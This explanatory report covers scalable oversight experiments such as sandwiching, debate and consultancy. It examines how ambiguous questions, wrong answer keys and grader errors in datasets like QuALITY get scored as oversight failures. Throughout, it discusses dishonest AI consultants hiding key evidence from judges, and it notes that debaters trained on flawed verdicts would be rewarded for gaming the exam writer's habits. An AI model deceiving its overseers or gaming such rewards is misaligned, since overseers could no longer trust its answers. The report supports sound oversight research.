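# Telling ambiguous questions apart from oversight failures in alignment benchmarks

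## What an oversight experiment measures and why a verdict can be marked wrong

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Developers train language models partly by having people rate a model's answers and moving the model towards the answers they prefer. This works while the raters can tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. For tasks where they can't, researchers have proposed oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures that a less informed judge uses to check the output of a better informed system. To test a protocol, researchers give a judge questions that the judge cannot answer alone, let the judge use the protocol, and compare each verdict with the answer key, which is the answer recorded as correct in the dataset.

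Every result of such an experiment depends on that last comparison. Some questions have more than one defensible answer, and others have a wrong answer in the key. In both cases, the experimenters can mark a well-reasoned verdict as a mistake and count it against the protocol.

### Sandwiching

An experiment on supervising a superior system needs someone who can tell whether the supervision succeeded. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to meet this need, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Cotra's main example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had been trained on a large amount of writing about illness, but it tended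 to imitate a random internet user when someone asked it about symptoms. Laypeople would try to get good advice out of it, and clinicians would check how well they had done. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed the strict condition that the experts take no part in the training process.

In an early test, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had participants answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects that the participants lacked knowledge of. Others came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, where the experimenters deliberately limited participants' knowledge by allowing five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words. Participants working alone averaged 57%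 on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. The model scored 66% and 67% at its best, and participants using the model scored 75% and 77%.

Those percentages rest on a simplification that Bowman and colleagues acknowledge. In the full design, experts review the outcome at the end of each cycle, but the experiment used stored labels instead. This is a sensible simplification, and most later work has made it too, but it removes the experts' chance to object to a badly posed question. Bowman and colleagues list the use of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the limits of their study, because real supervision rarely involves such clear-cut questions. However, the questions may not all have been unambiguous. The expert scores they quote for comparison are 90% for MMLU, which is the dataset makers' guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve, and 93.5% for QuALITY, from people who read without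 a time limit. These scores suggest that even experts disagree with the answer key on a noticeable share of the questions.

As models improve, the top layer of the sandwich also shrinks, because fewer people can outperform the model. Cotra's appendix considers the case where a model is better than every human at some task, so that no reference group remains, and guesses that techniques that worked inside the sandwich would probably keep working. That guess is only as good as the evidence that those techniques worked, and the evidence is their agreement with answer keys.

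### Debate, consultancy and the score

The best-known protocol is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge, who gives the verdict. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the debater with the true answer the advantage.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The judges had not read the story in question and saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. For comparison, the researchers introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where one persuasive system faces one uninformed rater. Judges chose the keyed answer in 84%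 of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also reports that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, across several experiments with human and AI judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more readily with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate.

These comparisons all use judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the key, but their baselines differ. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a condition in which the judge answers without help, while *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human judges with their own earlier beliefs and reports a rise from 41% to 58%. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that judge accuracy against a consultancy baseline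 is the wrong metric for alignment, and proposes measuring how far a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception instead. The objection has merit, but the proposed metric also requires a key, since an experimenter must still decide which of the two answers was truthful.

When informed people dispute the answer keys to some of a dataset's questions, accuracy is better compared with the ceiling than with a perfect score. The ceiling is the accuracy that a fully informed judge would reach on the whole dataset, including these contested items. Michael and colleagues used ratings that the debaters gave after each session to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% for their questions. The 84% accuracy they reported for debate is therefore 16 points below a perfect score but 8.5 points below the ceiling. The same choice of comparison comes up in every study of this kind, because some of a protocol's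 reported failure could have come from the questions.

### A question about metal fatigue

A metal part that carries a load easily once may crack after carrying it a million times. Basquin's law, which dates from 1910, describes the relation as a power law. In one common form it reads

σ = A · N^b

where σ is the amplitude of the repeated stress, N is the number of cycles before the part fails, and A and b are properties of the material, with b a small negative number. To get a single permissible stress out of the formula, an engineer has to decide how many cycles the part should survive. Where the problem does not supply that number, the engineer falls back on convention.

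*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, describes each solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable". But the answer to its fatigue question depends on how many cycles are assumed. The answer key assumes 10^7, though 10^6 is an equally standard choice. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) noted this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* when they dropped the question from their own study.

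Suppose A is 1,000 megapascals, b is −0.1, and the question asks what stress the part can withstand. The answer is 200 megapascals at 10^7 cycles and 251 at 10^6. If the answer key lists 200, then 251 would be an excellent choice for an experimenter who needs a plausible wrong option for a debate.

Suppose a judge with no engineering training hears that debate. One debater defends 200, quoting a reference work that uses ten million cycles, and the other defends 251, quoting one that uses a million. Both quotations are genuine and neither debater can refute the other, so the judge does best to stay at 50%. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the keyed answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who stays at 50% therefore gets −1, the same as for tossing a coin, before any deduction for extra rounds. A judge could reason without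 error, find the second debater more convincing, and put 95% on 251. That leaves 5% on the keyed answer, 200, for a score of −4.3.

The experimenters would also classify the debater who argued for 251 as dishonest, although everything that debater said was true. The case for debate relies on lies being hard to defend, and this debater told no lies. If a developer trained debaters on such verdicts, the reward would favour guessing the exam writer's habits. In a consultancy, an expert told to argue for 251 could give a flawless derivation, and the experimenters would count the judge who accepted it as deceived.

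The scorer has the easiest job, which is to compare 251 with 200 and enter a zero.

Michael and colleagues knew about this difficulty and told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct. They point out that debates on underspecified questions then become about what the writer had in mind and what mistakes he or she might have made. The instruction gives everyone in the experiment a definite target, but it also changes the skill being tested, because an engineer designing a real bracket doesn't care what an exam writer was thinking. A useful adviser would ask how many cycles the bracket has to survive, and Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters in real use may need to get that sort of information from the judge first.

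### Five reasons for a mismatch

Adding the words "at ten million cycles" repairs the fatigue question, making 200 right and 251 wrong. Comparing the repaired version with the original distinguishes the possible reasons for a mismatch between the verdict and the key.

The protocol may have failed. The debater for 251 steers the discussion away from the cycle count, the opponent never brings it back, and the judge picks 251 without learning the deciding fact. Consultancy is especially vulnerable to this failure. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had been unable to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

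The judge may also have made a careless mistake, either by overlooking the cycle count when the opponent stated it plainly or by ending the session before anyone could state it. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round. An oversight failure is a wrong verdict on a clear, correctly keyed question despite the protocol's help, so these mistakes still count. A protocol that only works for judges who never lose concentration is not worth much. Unlike hidden evidence, though, careless mistakes have easy remedies, such as a compulsory second round.

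The three remaining reasons are unrelated to how well the judge supervised. The question may be ambiguous, so that careful, fully informed people can defend more than one answer, as they can with the original fatigue question. The key may also be wrong. The question specifies ten million cycles, but its writer may have calculated the answer for one million and recorded 251, in which case a judge who correctly chooses 200 is marked wrong. The same error would give full marks to a judge whom a debater had fooled into choosing 251, so a wrong key can raise a protocol's score as well as lower it. Finally, the grader may misread a correct answer. If a judge writes "2.0 × 10^8 pascals", a program that looks for the text "200 MPa" will reject it, although the two values are equal.

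Multiple-choice experiments mostly avoid grader error because a letter is hard to misread, but the error can be large with free-form answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a strict mathematics grader rejected some responses that a strong language model accepted. In about 68% of these, either the answer was correct but in a form the strict grader could not parse, or the reference answer was defective. Language models used as graders tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of automatic graders, cites a model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems, though it also describes a grader that errs heavily towards rejection.

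Whichever of the five reasons applies, the results file shows only a verdict marked wrong. Someone has to go back to the question to tell the reasons apart.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, did re-examine the answers marked wrong. Their system certifies an answer only after AI judges have accepted each step of the reasoning. On a cleaned-up portion of Humanity's Last Exam, it certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the key. A panel of four AI models then voted on the nine mismatches, once with the source of each answer hidden and once with it shown. The panel consistently backed the system on two and the key on one, and Saldivar and Slivinski classed the other six as ambiguous. The system therefore made nine errors if every mismatch counts, but only one clear error according to the panel. These results call for some caution because half the panel came from the same model family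 as judges used in the system, and because the researchers' more generous figure of 105 correct out of 105 includes the answer on which the panel sided with the key. Even so, the label "wrong" covered several different situations on a set of questions that other researchers had already checked.

### Why difficulty and ambiguity look alike

Saldivar and Slivinski called six cases ambiguous. On one, all four panel members voted both times that neither answer was clearly right. On another, two members voted for the system's answer and two for the key both times, so nobody voted that the question was ambiguous. The first question looks faulty. The second might be too, or it might be clear but so hard that half the panel got it wrong.

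The votes cannot show whether a question is difficult or ambiguous, because both produce disagreement. People disagree on a hard question because some of them make mistakes, and on an ambiguous one because each has found a defensible answer. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) treats the complexity of an item, disagreement among annotators (the people who label data) and uncertainty as intertwined, with similar root causes. It warns against treating disagreement as mere noise, though people often do. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) mention managers who blamed widespread disagreement on carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, when it was more likely that the task had no determinate answer.

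Harvey and colleagues also divide what this report calls ambiguity into two kinds, according to whether the missing information belongs in the instructions or in the item itself. The fatigue question could be either kind. It would become answerable if the instructions said to assume ten million cycles whenever a problem gives no figure, or if the problem itself gave the number of cycles, but more effort from the judge would not help.

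Disagreement over a hard question should shrink as people gain time and knowledge. Most lay judges given a textbook and an afternoon will get the repaired fatigue question right. The same afternoon may leave them more divided than before over the original, ambiguous question, once they have read enough to discover that there are two conventions. QuALITY is built around a similar contrast, between readers who had 45 seconds with a story and readers who had as long as they liked.

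## QuALITY: separating hard from ambiguous with timed and untimed readers

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) was designed to test whether language models could understand long texts. Each question needed one correct answer that nobody could find by searching for a keyword. Meeting both requirements is difficult because the easiest way to make a question hard is to make it vague, so the researchers tried every question on both timed and untimed readers. Researchers who study debate later adopted the dataset because a judge who hasn't read the story is a convenient non-expert, and they also adopted its answer key.

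Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. The rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. No text is longer than about 6,000 words.

### Paying for questions that are hard and clear

Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers through a freelancing site, half of whom had taught English or literature. Each text went to two writers, who each wrote ten questions with four answer options and marked one as correct. Writers earned $12.50 per text, plus a $1.20 bonus for each question that met three conditions. Most untimed readers had to agree with the writer's answer, most of them had to rate the question answerable and unambiguous, and most timed readers had to get it wrong. A writer who made a question hard by making it vague would therefore usually lose the bonus. On average, about four in ten questions earned it.

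The readers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 148 people who took a qualifying test, 45 passed. The test had ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, candidates had to spot at least one of those two and answer nearly all the clear questions correctly. Pang and colleagues later found that one of the eight questions they had meant to be clear was also ambiguous, and they left it out of the scoring. They missed it even though they were watching for ambiguity, which suggests that question writers can easily overlook ambiguity in their own questions.

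### Forty-five seconds with the text

In speed validation, which measures difficulty, five annotators answer each question. They can study the question and its options for as long as they like before pressing a button that reveals the text. They have 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and five more seconds to choose an answer after it disappears. A question counts as HARD if more than half of the annotators get it wrong, and as EASY otherwise.

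To check that annotators were trying, Pang and colleagues mixed in questions of their own that a quick search could answer. The annotators answered 83.8% of these correctly, against 48.2% of the writers' questions. They also improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching, so the same question could have been labeled HARD early on and EASY later. The HARD label therefore mainly shows that a quick search failed, and is weak evidence of how hard the question is for someone who has read the story.

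Nor does timed failure rule out an ambiguous question or a wrong key. Only readers with enough time can help to do that.

### As long as it takes

In untimed validation, annotators read the whole text and then answer all 20 questions about it. Three validators answered each question in the training set, and five answered each question in the development and test sets.

After answering each question, the validators said whether it was answerable and unambiguous. They could reply that one option was "the most correct", that two or more were equally correct, or that the question was unclear or had nothing to do with the text. They also estimated how much of the text a reader would need, and named the best distractor, which is the incorrect option most likely to tempt somebody who hasn't read closely.

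In their data release notes, Pang and colleagues define the key as a majority vote of the validators and the writer. But the writer's vote never breaks a tie, so in practice the key is whichever option more than half of the validators chose. A question stayed in the dataset if it had such an option and more than half of the validators rated it clear. Of the 7,620 questions, 6,737 (88.4%) passed, and almost exactly half of those were HARD.

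For a HARD question in the final dataset, most timed readers therefore answered incorrectly while most untimed readers agreed on the answer, as one would expect if the question is difficult but clear. Disagreement among untimed readers is weaker evidence of ambiguity, because they can also disagree when a question is very subtle.

The answer key differs from the writer's own answer on 274 questions, about 4% of those written. This gives a rough limit on how many questions could have been pure toss-ups. If validators chose between two answers at random, their majority would contradict the writer half the time. Even if all 274 disagreements arose this way, only about 550 questions, or 7% of the total, would have been toss-ups.

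The true number could be higher, because the procedure removed some of the disagreement. When a validator disagreed with the writers on at least 40% of the questions about a text, Pang and colleagues assumed that the validator had misunderstood something crucial and replaced that validator's answers with someone else's. They were probably right in most cases, but the same rule would also discard the answers of a careful reader who had understood the story differently. For ten texts that kept failing this test, they suspected that the writer might have misread the text instead, and kept all the answers.

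### What fresh readers made of the key

The validators' votes created the key, so their agreement with it (91.2% for individual answers) is partly circular. Pang and colleagues therefore recruited three new annotators for each of 367 questions about 20 texts. The new annotators' majority answer matched the key on 93.5% of the questions, the figure Bowman and colleagues quoted for comparison. The rate was 97.0% on EASY questions and 89.1% on HARD ones.

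These percentages imply about 24 mismatches, of which about 18 were on HARD questions. The 89.1% comes from only about 160 questions, so sampling error alone could move it by about five points in either direction. It is also the score of a three-person majority vote, which will usually be more accurate than a single reader. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) treats 89% as a lower bound for expert readers on the paper's more strictly filtered questions. That bound is plausible for a panel but less certain for one person.

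The clarity ratings are harder to interpret. In the original validation, individual validators rated HARD questions clear 92.8% of the time and EASY ones 95.1% of the time. Their answers agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.71. The new annotators marked 98.5% of the questions as answerable and unambiguous but disagreed with the answer key on 6.5%, so they seem to have found no problem with most of the questions on which they disagreed with the key.

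Some of these readers had presumably misread the story. Others may have settled on a defensible interpretation without noticing another. A reader who sees only one meaning in an ambiguous question will rate it as clear.

### Requiring every validator to agree

Pang and colleagues released every validator's answers for the training and development sets, so later researchers could require more than a simple majority. Michael and colleagues kept only HARD questions on which every untimed validator had chosen the keyed answer. They also dropped questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. Khan and colleagues also required that every validator had rated the question unambiguous and that the writer's answer matched the key.

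Other debate studies selected questions less strictly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) sampled from the HARD subset. The experiments in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) used 500 questions for validation and 1,586 for training. The total, 2,086, is the size of QuALITY's development set with the EASY questions included, so there was apparently no further filtering.

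To see what unanimity achieves, suppose that a question has two equally defensible answers and that each validator independently picks one of them at random. The probability that all n validators pick the same answer is

2 × (1/2)^n = (1/2)^(n−1)

which comes to 1/4 for three validators and 1/16 for five. The simple majority rule would have kept every one of these questions, since three votes divided between two answers always leave one answer with at least two. Five votes always produce a majority too. On its own, the majority rule can only catch questions that scatter the votes over three or more options.

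The number of validators therefore matters considerably. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are toss-ups and the other 900 are so clear that every validator gets them right. A unanimous vote of three keeps 25 of the toss-ups, which then make up 2.7% of the remaining questions. A unanimous vote of five keeps about six, or 0.7%. Michael and colleagues took 59% of their questions from the training set, with three validators each, and 41% from the development set, with five. In this example, their mixture would contain about 1.9% toss-ups. Khan and colleagues also required the writer to agree. A toss-up passes that check half the time, so the share of toss-ups kept falls to 1/8 with three validators and 1/32 with five.

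In practice, readers of an ambiguous question seldom split evenly between two answers. If a share p of readers prefers the more popular answer, the probability that n readers all agree is p^n + (1−p)^n, which rises quickly as the split becomes more uneven.

| Readers who prefer the more popular answer | Three validators all agree | Five validators all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70% | 37% | 17% |
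| 80% | 52% | 33% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |

An ambiguous question will thus usually pass if nine readers in ten favour the same interpretation. The bottom row also describes a clear question that one reader in ten gets wrong through carelessness. Requiring unanimity discards 27% of such questions with three validators and 41% with five. This loss is acceptable in an oversight experiment because the experimenters mainly need questions whose answers an informed person can be trusted to know.

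The filter also seems to have left more disputed questions than the coin-flip example suggests. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for questions that had already passed the filter. If 1.9% of those questions were toss-ups, a judge would get half of them right by luck, and the ceiling would be about 99%. Either the debaters judged the questions more harshly than the validators had, or the validators' choices were less independent than coin flips.

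### What the clarity rating adds

The clarity rating lets a validator report that another option was just as good, which their answer alone doesn't show. It can therefore expose an ambiguous question even when everyone has picked the same answer. It can also keep a hard question from being mistaken for an ambiguous one, if a validator gets it wrong but still reports that it has a single best answer.

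How much the rating helps depends on how often people notice ambiguity. A toss-up question with three validators passes the unanimity filter with probability 1/4. If each validator notices the ambiguity half the time, independently of the others and of the answer chosen, the chance that the question passes both checks is 1/8 when only a majority must rate it clear, as in the original dataset, and 1/32 when all three must, as Khan and colleagues require.

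However, if each validator notices the ambiguity only one time in ten, the majority rule for clarity removes hardly anything, and about 24% of toss-ups pass both checks. Even under the stricter rule, 18% pass. The fresh annotators flagged few of the questions on which they disagreed with the key, which gives some reason to think that people often fail to notice ambiguity.

### Paid to agree

The validators also had a financial reason not to report ambiguity. Pang and colleagues paid them $6.50 for each text, plus 50 cents for every question on which both their answer and their clarity rating matched the majority. With 20 questions per text, this bonus could reach $10, and it averaged $8.13, more than half of the average validator's total pay.

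Reading a long story carefully takes most of an hour, and many people would skim without some reward for accuracy. There was no independent answer key to measure accuracy against, so agreement with the majority was the obvious substitute. It works well for clear questions, because the best way to match other careful readers is to read carefully.

The best strategy changes when a question is ambiguous, because a validator who can defend two answers earns more by predicting which one the others will choose. The instructions encouraged something similar, since validators who found it impossible to say which option was correct were supposed to select the one "closest to correct". The same incentive applies to the clarity rating. Validators rated more than nine questions in ten as clear, so someone who suspected a problem would normally do better to rate the question as clear anyway.

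This kind of guessing skews votes that would otherwise split evenly. Suppose two answers are equally defensible, but the wording suggests which one the writer had in mind, and 80% of validators choose it. The chance of a unanimous vote then rises from 25% to 52% with three validators, and from 6% to 33% with five. The validators would look more certain, even though the story still supported both answers equally.

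Some evidence suggests that the wording does give hints. Pang and colleagues trained a language model to answer from the questions and options alone, and it chose the keyed answer 43.3% of the time overall and 38.2% on HARD questions, where random guessing would give 25%. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, people who saw only a question and two options, with no story and no debate, were right 60% of the time. Part of this success must come from common sense about what happens in stories, and it doesn't show that validators relied on such hints when they had the text. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges rarely thought they could tell which answer was right before hearing any arguments. They initially gave both answers probabilities between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

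Having to guess the writer's intention may matter less in reading comprehension. When a question asks how a character feels, the best available definition of "correct" may be the answer most careful readers would take the writer to mean. Many QuALITY questions are of this kind. Of the 500 that Pang and colleagues examined, 28% called for an interpretation beyond what the text states, or asked about symbolism or themes. But a judge who reaches the other defensible answer is still marked wrong, as with the fatigue question, and the validators' agreement hides the reason.

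### From four options to two

The validators rated questions with four options, but most debate experiments use only two. Michael and colleagues kept the keyed answer and the wrong option that the untimed validators had most often named as the best distractor. Khan and colleagues also paired the keyed answer with the best distractor. This gives the dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend. A language model assigned an absurd answer may concede, which makes the judge's task too easy.

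In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) selected strong distractors from a draft of QuALITY for an earlier experiment. They kept only questions with a wrong option that at least three of five timed readers had picked, or that more than half of the untimed readers had named as the best distractor. One question asks what clearly showed the humility of Si, a retired space pilot. The keyed answer is that Si doesn't expect to be treated as a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The distractor is Si's quaint behaviour at a banquet held to present Si with a gold watch. The person hired to argue for the distractor pointed out that Si cares little for symbols of prestige and wants only enough money to live on. A reader could reasonably find humility in both scenes.

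Choosing the best distractor can therefore concentrate ambiguity. Suppose two of a question's four options are defensible, the key and one rival. If the experimenters pair the key with one of the other three options at random, as was the general rule in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the rival appears only a third of the time, and otherwise the question is no longer ambiguous. If they choose the best distractor, they will usually pick the rival. They won't always, because Pang and colleagues asked for the option that would tempt a careless reader, while a defensible rival tempts careful readers too. The validators also agreed only weakly on which distractor was best.

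Removing options can make a question clearer even when the strongest distractor stays. One QuALITY question asks which word least describes a character called McGill. A reader who hesitates among three of the four words may have no trouble with only two, because there is only one comparison to make. The two remaining answers may also show what a loosely worded question was meant to ask. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* calls the overall effect of reducing four options to two "unclear" for a different reason, which is that a judge given four options hears four arguments and so probably learns more about the story.

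The original clarity ratings don't show whether cutting a question to two options made it more or less clear, because the validators never saw the two-option version. For their experiments with human judges, Khan and colleagues read every question with its remaining pair of answers and removed questions that no longer made sense, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. If "all of the above" is the correct answer and the distractor is one of the statements above it, both of the judge's options are true.

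## What annotator agreement shows and what it leaves open

Every filter in QuALITY counts votes, either for an answer or for a question's clarity. Dataset makers usually condense such votes into an agreement coefficient, which they report as evidence of good labels. A high value shows that annotators used the labels consistently, but they can be consistently wrong. It is also impossible to tell from a low value alone why annotators disagreed.

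### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It overstates how much they have in common, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels without looking at the items. It equals the product of the two annotators' rates for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts.

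Suppose two annotators check 100 questions for ambiguity, with these results:

| | B says clear | B says ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says clear | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A says ambiguous | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

They agree on 91 questions. But since both call nearly everything clear, chance alone would produce almost as much agreement:

P_e = 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.896

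κ = (0.91 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.13

If about half the questions had been ambiguous and the annotators had still agreed on 91, P_e would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.82.

The two annotators agreed on 91% of the questions, but their kappa was only 0.13. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because between them they flagged ten questions as ambiguous and agreed on only one. That matters more than the 91% for anyone hoping to use their ratings to remove ambiguous questions. However, kappa here depends on a handful of questions. If both annotators had flagged just two of the nine on which they split, it would have been 0.42.

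Pang and colleagues preferred raw agreement for QuALITY's clarity question because they considered chance-corrected values less useful when answers are so skewed. Individual ratings matched the majority 92.6% of the time. Their point about kappa is fair, but while the 92.6% shows that validators found most questions clear, it is very weak evidence that they agreed on which ones were not. If each validator had marked a random 6% of questions as unclear, their ratings would still have matched the majority about 94% of the time.

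### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two people. Fleiss's kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, covers any fixed number. If n annotators label each item, and n_ij of them give item i the label j, then the agreement on that item is the share of annotator pairs who match:

P_i = Σ_j n_ij (n_ij − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

When five validators split four to one, six of their ten pairs agree, so P_i is 0.6. A three-to-two split gives 0.4. P_o is the average of P_i over all items, and P_e is the sum of the squared overall label frequencies. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa.

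Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels that different annotators gave to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two labels drawn from the whole dataset. Alpha can be calculated even when some labels are missing. Researchers can also define a distance between labels, so that "correct" versus "partly correct" counts as a smaller disagreement than "correct" versus "wrong". For the 100 questions above, Fleiss's kappa is 0.13 and alpha is 0.14, so the choice of coefficient makes almost no difference there.

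Researchers often treat an alpha below about 0.67 as too low to rely on. QuALITY's reading questions are above that threshold, but the median alpha for the choice of best distractor was only 0.21.

### Different causes behind the same number

Suppose two annotators answer 100 questions with two options each, both options are equally common, and the annotators agree on 90, giving a kappa of 0.8. They may have been careless, each slipping on a random 5% of questions, in which case a third vote would settle nearly every dispute correctly. Agreement would be the same if 80 questions were clear and 20 were ambiguous, with each annotator picking one of two valid readings at random. A third vote would then create a majority, but the majority's answer wouldn't be the right one just because it won. Agreement would also be the same if the 20 questions were clear but so hard that both annotators guessed.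 The third vote would then be another guess, and only someone with more knowledge could settle the disputes.

All these causes can turn up in one dataset. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) asked annotators whether the answer to a question depends on when or where someone asks it. Fleiss's kappa was 0.62 for time and 0.56 for place. Agreement was lower on datasets with very vague queries, such as how much to trust friends, and on questions that require specialist knowledge, such as the cause of smog in China. Annotators also split on "when were electric trains introduced", because the question could be about the world or about the asker's own country. A reader who sees only the 0.56 can't tell how much of the disagreement came from missing knowledge and how much from questions like the one about trains.

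High agreement doesn't rule out ambiguity either. Zhang and Choi point out that questions whose answers change over time are common in existing datasets, because the annotators all gave the answer that was current at the time. Annotators working at the same time don't notice that such a question leaves out the date. Asked who had made the most three-point shots in the NBA, everyone in 2005 could agree on Reggie Miller, and everyone in 2014 on Ray Allen.

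Annotators can also make the same mistake. Kappa and alpha subtract only the agreement that label frequencies would produce by chance, so if everybody follows the same misleading instruction, the coefficients go up. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two annotators who consistently agree because both pay too much attention to the words two sentences have in common.

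### The Dawid–Skene model

Most datasets need a single answer key, even when annotators disagree. A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates each annotator's reliability without a known answer key and weights the votes accordingly.

The model assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes directly. Each annotator has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each label that the annotator might assign for each possible true label. The usual procedure begins by treating the majority answers as provisional truths. It estimates every annotator's error rates from them, then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item:

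P(true label is k | votes) ∝ p_k × Π_a π_a(x_a | k)

Here p_k is the overall share of items with true label k, and π_a(x_a | k) is the probability that annotator a gives the label x_a when the truth is k. The formula multiplies the annotators' probabilities together because the model also assumes that their mistakes are independent given the true label. The two steps then alternate until the estimates stop changing.

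This works well when the assumptions hold. An annotator who often confuses two diagnoses has less influence on those cases, and a reliable minority can outweigh an unreliable majority.

If we assume that every question has one correct answer, we count differences in interpretation as mistakes when a question is ambiguous. Suppose two answers are equally common overall and each of five validators is 90% reliable. Each vote in an answer's lead then multiplies the odds that it is correct by nine. A three-to-two split gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and a four-to-one split gives odds of 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if both answers are equally good and the validators choose between them at random, they will split four to one or more unevenly 37.5% of the time, and the calculation will wrongly show that one answer is almost certainly the only correct one.

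It also lowers the reliability estimate of whoever chose the less popular reading. An annotator who always takes questions literally, while the others guess what the writer meant, would get a low estimate and have little influence on the answer key. Later models in the same family add a difficulty level for each item. They would treat a question with two equally plausible readings as a very hard question with one true answer.

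### A hundred opinions on each item

One way to tell an annotator's mistake from a lasting disagreement is to ask many more people. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The usual labels are entailment if it follows, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. About two-thirds of the items came from SNLI and MNLI, two natural language inference datasets, and were ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The rest came from αNLI, where annotators choose which of two events better explains how a story turned out.

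Nie and colleagues wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to check whether people were paying attention. Instead they used control items that more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had labeled the same way. New annotators had to get five of these right, and about 40% of those who tried the SNLI and MNLI test failed. After that, one item in ten was a control, and Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on controls fell below 75% or who missed four in a row. The controls measure carelessness on items where ambiguity can't explain a wrong answer.

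Two SNLI items show how the extra labels can distinguish a label that most people reject from an item with no majority answer. The five original annotators had voted three to two for entailment on both. In the first item, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Of the new annotators, 93 chose neutral and seven chose entailment. In the second, a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached, and annotators judged whether it follows that the person is "falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50.

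The new majority differed from the old label on 11% of the αNLI items, 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had picked the SNLI and MNLI items because the votes on them were close. The items where the label differed make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set, but the remaining items in those sets were not checked.

The majority answer from a hundred people can change when a different hundred are asked. Nie and colleagues put 200 items from each dataset to a second group of a hundred, and the two majorities agreed on 97% of the αNLI items, 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items. A model that predicted one group's majority perfectly would therefore get about one in seven of those MNLI items wrong when scored against the other's. The language models of the time made most of their errors on items with low human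 agreement. Their accuracy was about 90% on the items with the most agreement and close to 50% on those with the least.

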